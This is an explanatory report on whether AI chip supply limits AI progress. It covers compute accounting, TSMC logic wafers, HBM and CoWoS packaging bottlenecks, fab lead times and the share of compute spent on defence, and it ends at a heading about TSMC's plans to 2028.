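# Whether chip supply limits AI progress: GPU production, foundry capacity, and the division of compute between training and defence

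## What AI compute is and what it means for its supply to be a limit

AI compute is the computing work available for developing and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The amount depends on how many specialised chips are running, how fast they are and how long they run. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips. The American firm Nvidia designed about half of those sold by late 2025, and its chips supply most of the world's AI computing power. In 2026 buyers wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. Executives and policy analysts now call chips a limit on AI progress, but they mean several different things by it.

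An AI model is a large collection of numbers, and both training and using it consist mostly of multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while a laptop's processor does only a few. Nvidia calls its chips graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from video-game hardware. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job.

### How compute is counted

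The smallest unit of compute is the operation, which is one multiplication or one addition. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the numbers doubles a chip's speed (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026), so a speed rating is of little use without the number format.

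An H100 running at its full theoretical speed for a day would do about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Real jobs run slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes in its cost estimates that the long first stage of training reaches 15% to 35% of the theoretical speed.

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

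This compares chips by their rated computing speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. Leaving them out can make a large difference to estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

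Developers also state the size of their fleets in gigawatts of electrical power. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its own at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s. But OpenAI also uses newer chips that do more work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates its fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers whole data centres or only their computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, a whole data centre may draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment.

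### What developers use it for

Most of a developer's compute goes to research, final training runs and inference. Research includes running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions, whether for paying customers or for the developer's own staff. The term "research compute" covers both research and final training runs, since both serve to develop models. Final runs are the smaller part of it at the three companies Epoch AI examined, so a chip shortage may limit the number of ideas a developer's researchers can test sooner than it limits the size of the developer's next model.

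The same chips can often serve all three purposes, and a developer can move them from one to another. But the developer may have no control over compute that a cloud partner uses to sell access to the developer's models.

### The firms in the chain

| Role | What the firm does | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Draws up the blueprint of the chip | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| Design partner | Turns Google's blueprint into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC | Broadcom |
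| Foundry | Manufactures chips to other firms' designs | TSMC |
| Memory maker | Makes high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the calculating part of the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Toolmaker | Builds the machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon | ASML |
| Cloud company | Runs data centres full of chips and rents out their use | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
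| AI developer | Trains models and offers them to users | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |

Google appears in several rows because it designs chips, rents them out and owns an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. When either wants more compute, it signs a contract with a cloud company, which orders chips from a designer. The designer needs manufacturing capacity at TSMC and memory from three suppliers. Each firm in this chain has to judge whether the demand will last. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, and its chips come through a separate manufacturing chain.

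### What it means for chips to be the limit

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output, so that only more of it would raise output. Take a simple case in which compute needs only chips and data centres with power to run them:

running compute = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (chips the powered data centres can run)

Suppose there are 10 million H100-equivalents of chips and enough power to run 12 million. Chips are the binding constraint, because another million would add a million H100-equivalents of running compute, while another power station would add nothing. Once the supply of chips passes 12 million, power becomes the binding constraint and further chips sit in warehouses.

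*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a similar reversal in the other direction. It argues that power was the most common constraint on building AI compute in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest one in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". The bottleneck also differs between firms. Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI's executives named chips.

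The computing capacity that new chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chip supply could still have been the binding constraint throughout, if buyers had the power and money to install more.

Four claims tend to run together in talk of a chip shortage, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

High chip prices don't by themselves show that chips are in short supply. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI, but the 2022 chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so compute became cheaper. High prices may also come from a lack of competition, which can let a firm keep a large margin even without a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's later B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000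 to $40,000.

*Buyers want more than the industry makes.* This is a claim about unmet demand at the going price. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity, and price data showing that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, although ageing chips normally get cheaper. The rental price is better evidence because orders can overstate demand. In the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be safe, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders ended up with unused capacity.

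*Compute grows more slowly than it would otherwise.* Here the comparison is with a world nobody can observe, in which chips are plentiful but power and money are as limited as they are now. If data centres in that world would have run out of electricity at nearly the same point, the chip shortage reduces compute only slightly, even if many buyers complain about it.

*Capabilities grow more slowly as a result.* CNAS researchers write that a developer short of compute can tighten limits on customers, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product. They write that each option reduces revenue and slows capability progress, but they do not measure the slowdown. Some options affect capabilities more directly than others. Cutting research or shrinking the next model does so directly, while the stricter peak-hour limits that Anthropic introduced in March 2026 fell on users.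 Those limits may have reduced Anthropic's revenue, and so the research it could fund later.

### Stock and flow

The stock of chips is everything in use at a given time, and the flow is what factories add in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

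A shortage limits how much compute chipmakers can add each year, but the total in use can keep growing for years after annual output stops growing. If the industry made exactly 10 million H100-equivalents every year and each chip lasted five years, the stock would be 20 million after two years. Over the next three years it would reach 30, 40 and 50 million, growing by 50%, then 33%, then 25%. From the sixth year, the oldest chips would wear out as fast as new ones arrived, and the stock would stay at 50 million. Epoch AI estimates that real AI chips last perhaps three to six years.

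The stock of AI compute can keep tripling every year only if yearly output also triples. To triple a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, factories must add 40 million, and to triple it again the next year they must add 120 million. Better chip designs supply part of that increase. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a factory that makes the same number of chips each year produces more H100-equivalents.

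### The argument to be tested

The case that chip supply slows AI progress has four premises:

1. Chip output can grow only so fast.
2. Leading developers cannot escape this for long by taking a larger share of the chips.
3. Capabilities grow more slowly when compute does.
4. Better algorithms and automated research cannot make up the difference.

If all four are true, chip supply makes AI capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would, though they could still grow quickly.

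Premise 1 rests mainly on how long it takes to build a new chip factory, which is two to four years or longer. CNAS points out that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, before the current demand arrived. It is still unclear how much more AI chipmakers can get from existing factories by improving designs or outbidding smartphone makers for capacity.

Premise 2 depends on how quickly developers can increase their share of the world's compute. If a group of developers holds a share *s*, and its compute multiplies by *a* each year while the world's multiplies by *b*, its share after *t* years is *s* × (*a*/*b*)ᵗ. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their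 compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's. Until then, a worldwide chip shortage need not slow the two companies if they can pay for the chips, because other users go without. "For long" in the premise may therefore mean several years, or fewer if four or five developers expand at that pace.

On premise 3, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calls the growth of compute "a crucial ingredient" in better capabilities, and few people in the field would disagree. But we cannot infer from this how much progress a developer loses when its compute triples in a year instead of quadrupling.

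Premise 4 is easiest to see through effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far, effective compute grows twelvefold. If physical growth drops to threefold, algorithms must improve fourfold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. AI systems that do research might achieve that, but the same shortage might also hold them back, since testing a new algorithm takes chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff now get 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, but does not estimate how much.

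The same publication reports that, in the training work OpenAI analysed, new security rules in August 2026 cut the chips allotted to one class of its models by 59% in a week. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other work waiting for compute. Premise 4 depends on how much progress that work brought, which these figures don't measure.

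Whether security work loses compute when chips are short is a separate question about how developers and others divide the supply, not how much there is. Defensive compute is used to find and repair software flaws, detect attacks, or test and monitor AI systems for safety. It can be substantial, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A developer could protect defensive compute in a severe shortage or cut it in a mild one, so even if all four premises are true, they don't determine how much compute defence gets.

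## The steps in making an AI chip and which of them caps output

An AI chip has three main ingredients: logic dies that do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data, and the packaging that joins the two. A chip that lacks any one of them can't ship. Premise 1, that chip output can grow only so fast, therefore depends on the supply of the scarcest ingredient. Which ingredient was scarcest changed at least twice between 2024 and 2026.

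### From blank wafer to finished chip

Manufacture begins with a logic wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC builds up circuits on it layer by layer, then cuts it into rectangular dies. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Nvidia's B200 uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, made on a variant of the 5 nm node that TSMC markets as 4 nm. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, written for a more detailed version of the same data, measures from the completion of the wafer, about 10 weeks before shipment.

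Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. TSMC needs these stacks before it can begin the last stage, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging. It sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. Many interposers fit on one wafer, so the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers too. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, so a chip that ships in December went into packaging in October and contains logic dies from August.

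Some of the product fails at each stage, and the share that works is called the yield. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI's central estimate of the yield for the B200's dies is 60%, with a range of 40% to 70%. Its range for packaging is 65% to 95%. A packaging failure wastes more than a die failure, because nobody can recover the good dies and memory inside a bad package. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would give an eighth more chips from the same logic, memory and packaging lines. In 2024 Nvidia raised the B200's low early yields by changing one of the templates used to print the chip's circuits.

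### The scarcest input sets the number of chips

Put as a formula, output is the smallest of three numbers:

chips made = the smallest of
(logic wafers available) ÷ (logic wafers per chip),
(HBM available) ÷ (HBM per chip),
(CoWoS wafers available) ÷ (CoWoS wafers per chip)

The amounts per chip include an allowance for failures. About 60 dies of the B200's size fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, that leaves 36, enough for 18 chips at two dies each. If packaging succeeds nine times in ten, about 16 of those chips survive. The 192 gigabytes of memory in each chip cost $2,880 at about $15 a gigabyte, or $3,200 once failed packages are counted. Epoch AI uses a packaging price of $17,000 a wafer, and its *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a packaging cost of $1,100 per chip, which implies about 15 finished chips per packaging wafer.

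Now suppose that the whole world's supply in the first quarter of 2025 had gone into B200s:

| Input | World supply in the quarter | Needed per B200 | B200s it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm family | 491,000 | 1/16 of a wafer | 7.9 million |
| HBM | $6.5 billion | $3,200 | 2.03 million |
| CoWoS wafers | about 130,000 | 1/15 of a wafer | 1.95 million |

Packaging limits output here to 1.95 million chips. With 10% more packaging capacity, TSMC could package 2.15 million, but there is only enough memory for 2.03 million, so output would rise by 4%. Any further increase would need more packaging and more memory. Logic would not become the limit until both had grown about fourfold, and reaching that point would require using all 5 nm wafers for AI chips, leaving none for other buyers.

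A new chip design can also change which step limits output. By the fourth quarter of 2025 the HBM market had grown to $11.2 billion and packaging to about 190,000 wafers. That was enough memory for 3.5 million B200s and enough packaging for 2.85 million, so packaging would still have been the limit if every chip were a B200. But by then most of the AI chips Nvidia sold were B300s, which carry 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 192. At the same price per gigabyte, each B300 needs $4,800 of memory, so the supply was enough for only 2.33 million. If a packaging wafer holds as many B300s as B200s, there was still enough packaging for 2.85 million chips, and memory had become the limit.

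The 4% gap between memory and packaging in the first quarter is much smaller than the likely error in the figures used, so the example can't show which actually ran out first. Better evidence is how much of each input AI chips actually used.

### The share of each input that AI chips used in 2025

TSMC publishes neither its packaging capacity nor the number of wafers each customer buys, so Epoch AI estimated both. It found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the logic wafers at the 3 to 5 nm nodes. The more detailed version of the data gives slightly lower shares of roughly 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

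Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has around 90% of the world's capacity, the world total comes to about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, put TSMC's figure for that quarter at 385,000. Epoch AI estimated packaging capacity by drawing a straight line between analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year, which were 35,000 to 40,000 wafers for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. For memory, it relied mainly on Micron's public statements that the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

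On the demand side, it multiplied the number of chips sold by the inputs each chip needs, then added the scarce inputs used in chips that had not reached a customer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, and US export restrictions in April 2025 had stranded another 600,000 or more of the H20s it made for China.

Almost every one of these numbers is uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the answer many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The later version used 10,000 draws, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The published figure is the middle result, with an interval that contains 90% of the results and covers only the errors the ranges allow for.

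Some errors probably fall outside it. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so the number of chips sold has to be inferred, and nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of its inventory is memory and how much is half-finished chips. The original study leaves out stocks held for Google and Amazon, which makes their use look smaller than it was. Other analysts' estimates are fairly close. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of packaging wafers in 2024 at 192,000, against Epoch AI's 187,000. The two differ more on Google's chips in 2025, for which JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI 81,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include other customers of Broadcom. The trade site SemiWiki agrees with Epoch AI about Google's share, but Epoch AI took some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki, which makes that agreement weaker evidence.

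A share above 90% does not by itself show a shortage, because AI chips are almost the only use for HBM and CoWoS, and their designers would take nearly all of both even in a glut. The high share does show that these designers had almost no other buyers left to outbid, so making more chips required expanding HBM and CoWoS production. The evidence of a shortage comes from other facts, such as SK Hynix and Micron having sold their whole output for the year.

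The quarterly changes fit the pattern in the worked example. The four designers used 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% in the fourth, after TSMC had expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than these quarterly ones, and the 97% depends heavily on assumptions about when Nvidia built up its stocks.

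Part of that rise in memory use can't be repeated. Nvidia's share of the HBM market rose from 46% to 69% in a year, partly because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers. At its old share, Nvidia would have had about $16 billion of HBM in 2025 instead of $24.3 billion. So roughly a third of its supply came from displacing other buyers, and few of them were left by the end of the year.

### The squeeze at 3 nanometres

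Phones, computers and other products took 88% of advanced logic wafers, so AI chip designers seemed to have plenty more to buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025, because the designers could outbid other customers without waiting for new capacity. They could afford to because logic makes up less than 15% of what a B200 costs to produce. Doubling the price of a wafer would add less than $1,000 to a chip that sells for $30,000 or more.

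But the 12% figure pools 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, which are not interchangeable. Each chip is designed for one node, and most designs are final one to three years before production, according to *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) by TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan. For example, foundries might make a million advanced wafers a year, 600,000 at 5 nm and 400,000 at 3 nm. AI chips use 120,000, all at 5 nm, and phone and computer chips fill the 3 nm lines. If AI designers then move to 3 nm for their new chips, they still need only 12% of all advanced wafers, but that is now 30% of the output of 3 nm lines that are already full, while the 5 nm lines they used fall idle.

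Something close to this happened in 2026, while demand was also growing. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUv7 all use 3 nm. TrendForce notes that high-end phone and computer processors had not yet moved to 2 nm in large numbers, so they and the AI chips needed 3 nm capacity at the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from March, estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. This estimate includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI's 12% does not. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late that year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance.

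TSMC was adding 3 nm capacity, and TrendForce expected the world's 3 nm capacity to exceed that of the 5 and 4 nm nodes by the end of 2026. Chiam and colleagues still expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because new machines need new clean rooms, which take years to build. In the meantime, TSMC can give one customer more capacity only by taking it from another.

Phone makers are the most likely to get fewer 3 nm wafers. SemiAnalysis forecast that they would receive 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of those wafers would make about 0.7 million more Rubins, or 1.5 million more TPUv7s, while 5% would make only 0.1 million more Rubins. A quarter is about 109,000 wafers, so this allows only six or seven Rubins per wafer, far fewer than the 16 B200s in the example above. The difference may come from the processors and networking chips that a Rubin system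 also needs at 3 nm. Even the gain from a quarter of the wafers is modest next to the 26 million high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecasts for 2027 in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026).

It is less clear how readily TSMC moves wafers from phones to AI. Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers get clear priority over consumer electronics. CNAS writes that TSMC holds capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple together still dominated TSMC's advanced lines and that Amazon had recently gained 3 nm capacity. TSMC seems to be favouring AI customers while also protecting Apple, in which case the smaller phone chip firms are the most likely to lose capacity.

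The shortage of 3 nm wafers also doesn't affect every AI chip. It holds back the newest ones, such as Nvidia's Rubin, but not the older Blackwell family (the B200 and B300), which doesn't use the 3 nm node. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. A shortage of HBM holds back both old and new chips.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and the same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same kind of factory. But a wafer of HBM holds far fewer gigabytes than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Each HBM die is larger for the same capacity because some of its area goes to the vertical connections that run through the stack and to the circuits that let it move much more data at once. Stacking also increases the losses, because a stack works only if every layer does. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance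 of working, only about 78% of the stacks work.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that, overall, HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM to produce the same number of gigabytes. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable yields, which lowers usable output further.

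When a memory maker converts a line to HBM, it gives up three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM gained. Ordinary memory becomes scarce and expensive, which weakens the incentive to convert more lines. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS. By March 2026, the profit margin on ordinary memory had neared or passed that on HBM, because HBM was selling at prices fixed in earlier contracts. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI chip designers would have to pay more to get extra HBM, and that the negotiations over 2027 prices would test this.

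Expensive memory raises the price of phones, and if fewer people buy phones, some memory becomes available for other uses. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the ordinary memory released would equal, in gigabytes, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But a gigabyte of HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so if factories used the same wafers to make HBM, they would cover only 20% to 27% of demand. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%, and they believe the memory makers had already planned for that.

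The amount of HBM in each chip also keeps rising. The H100 carries 80 gigabytes, the H200 141 and the B300 288. If a new chip needs 50% more memory than the last, HBM output must grow 50% to make the same number of chips, although total compute still grows because each chip does more work. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

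In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and wrote that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030, though the company sells memory on multi-year contracts and so benefits from such a forecast.

### The dispute over packaging

Analysts disagreed during 2026 about whether packaging still limited AI chip output. Chiam and colleagues called it "tight but easing" in March, and CNAS repeated the phrase in May. TrendForce wrote in April that CoWoS had been short since 2023 and that the shortage would begin to ease only slightly by 2027. In July, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that description of CoWoS capacity from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei. Chen found capacity still short in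 September. In late November, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that TSMC's packaging lines were still full.

Much of the disagreement over whether packaging is tight or easing comes from describing either the size of the shortage or its trend. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a newsletter that draws on TrendForce's data, puts the shortfall in CoWoS packaging at about 20% of demand early in 2026, narrowing to about 10% by the end of the year. On those figures, it is fair to describe packaging as easing, though a customer who is 10% short would still call it tight.

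Full packaging lines do not show that packaging is the binding constraint, either. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC sizes its packaging capacity to match its supply of 3 nm wafers, since packaging lines are useless without dies. If TSMC plans well, it runs out of wafers and packaging at about the same time. The packaging lines are then full, but more packaging alone would add few chips, as in the B200 example, where it added only 4%.

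It remains disputed whether extra packaging alone would have produced more AI chips in 2026. It probably would have for Google early in the year. CNAS cites reports that a lack of CoWoS capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. TrendForce writes that Nvidia had booked wafers, packaging and memory well ahead and that Google was late in securing some parts. Google's position then improved. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments through Broadcom rose about 65% in the third quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips.

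A shortage of packaging is easier to work around than a shortage of 3 nm wafers. DIGITIMES reported that by November TSMC was serving AI chips first, and makers of server processors were taking their orders to outside packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor. Intel offers an alternative packaging process called EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to use. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of high-end AI chips in 2027 and other firms to package the rest. No other foundry offers a comparable alternative for 3 nm wafers, because Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at that node.

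Estimates of CoWoS capacity also differ widely. Epoch AI's sources put it at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, while TechSoda cites 120,000 to 140,000. For 2027, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month. That figure fits TechSoda's higher range, since TrendForce expects growth of more than 60%. Overall, the evidence suggests that 3 nm wafers and HBM are the tighter limits on AI chip output in late 2026, with packaging close behind. The case would be stronger if TSMC published its packaging capacity.

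### Optical parts and circuit boards

Finished chips have to be connected to one another before they can train a large model, and the parts for this have also run short. In March 2026 Natarajan Ramachandran, a marketing director at Broadcom, told reporters that TSMC's capacity had "choked the supply chain in 2026" and that lasers were scarce too. *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (Lee, 2026) reports that he also called the circuit boards inside optical transceivers an "unexpected" bottleneck. These transceivers turn a chip's electrical signals into light for a fibre cable, and the wait for their circuit boards had grown from about six weeks to six months.

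EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* still listed optical components and circuit boards among Broadcom's limits on 4 December 2026, but cited no new statement from the company. It added that such shortages can hold back the output of finished chips. A shortage of the boards Ramachandran described is more likely to leave finished chips in a warehouse, waiting for the equipment that links them. This would delay the use of the compute without changing the number of chips made.

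One newer optical product competes more directly with AI chips. Nvidia and Broadcom have begun shipping network switches with the optical parts built into the same package as the switching chip. TechNews' *NVIDIA、Broadcom CPO 交換器展開小量出貨，光引擎良率、先進封裝產能成擴產最大瓶頸* (2026), reporting research by TrendForce, names the low yield of the optical parts and a shortage of advanced packaging as the two main obstacles to making more of them. Ramachandran was not very worried about the shortages he listed, and expected new suppliers and added capacity to ease them over time.

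## How fast output can grow, and whether power or money runs short first

Buyers in 2026 were willing to pay a great deal for more AI chips, but chip supply responds to demand more slowly than supply in most markets. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years or longer to build, according to CNAS. Premise 1 depends on this delay, which slows AI only if developers would have the electricity and money to use more chips.

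### What takes so long

Chipmakers work in clean rooms, which are kept cleaner than an operating theatre because a speck of dust can destroy a chip. Builders have to finish these rooms before chipmakers can install the machines.

TSMC's Arizona site gives an idea of how long new fabs take. TSMC announced the site in 2020, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the first fab was still raising its output after five years of construction. The second fab's building was finished by October 2026, according to the TSMC earnings call transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC was then installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so even a finished building needs most of a year before it can produce chips in volume.

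Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates the wait for each step in adding compute:

| Step | Estimated wait |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Refitting an existing fab with new machines | about 2 years |
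| Building a new cutting-edge fab from scratch | 4 to 5 years |

The figure for a new fab is higher than CNAS's because it includes planning and permits as well as about three years of construction. A refit is quicker because the clean room already exists, and most of its two years is spent waiting for machines, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

TSMC has some faster ways to raise output. It is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers, shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, and getting more wafers out of the machines it has. TSMC does not publish how many wafers this adds. It can't convert all its 5 nm lines, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are still made on them.

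A higher price for wafers would probably not make output grow much faster. TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was already 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so new fabs pay well if they stay full. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before*).

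### Why chipmakers had not built more already

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics firms expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, and the carmakers couldn't get it back when car sales recovered. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Buyers then placed duplicate orders, and chipmakers who expanded to meet them lost money.

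Memory makers have been through such cycles many times. When memory is scarce, prices rise and every producer builds new fabs. These open a few years later, often all at once, and prices collapse. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today, after a series of bankruptcies. The survivors were losing money on memory again in 2023 and 2024, so they cut spending on new fabs just as demand for AI chips was rising quickly.

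Work on a fab that opens in 2026 started between about 2022 and 2024, a period when TSMC's investment dipped. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said he is "also very nervous" about AI demand and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company.

His caution makes commercial sense. TSMC risks more by overbuilding than by underbuilding, because it would have to pay for idle fabs, whereas a shortage would lose it some sales. Customers who want the most advanced chips have no other supplier and will still be waiting when the next fab opens. AI developers would much prefer that TSMC overbuilt, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has urged the company to "just build more capacity".

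AI demand also changes much faster than a fab can. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. A chipmaker that ordered a machine at the start of that period would have to wait at least a year for it.

The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* (April 2026) compares investment by AI chip buyers and their suppliers. The planned capital expenditure of five large cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose by 190% between 2024 and 2026, from $234 billion to $677 billion. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking machines, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment raised theirs by only 45%, from $153 billion to $223 billion.

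These figures make the mismatch look somewhat worse than it is. A cloud company that spends $1 billion on chips gets one batch, whereas a fab makes chips for years. Suppose a chipmaker spends $10 billion a year, and each $10 billion adds enough capacity for a million chips a year. Its annual output rises from one million chips to two, three and then four million without any increase in spending. But the growth rate drops from 100% to 50% and then to 33%, and to keep doubling its output the chipmaker would have to double its spending every year. Chip supply can therefore keep up for a while when suppliers' spending grows more slowly than their customers', but not for many years in a row.

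### TSMC's plans to 2028

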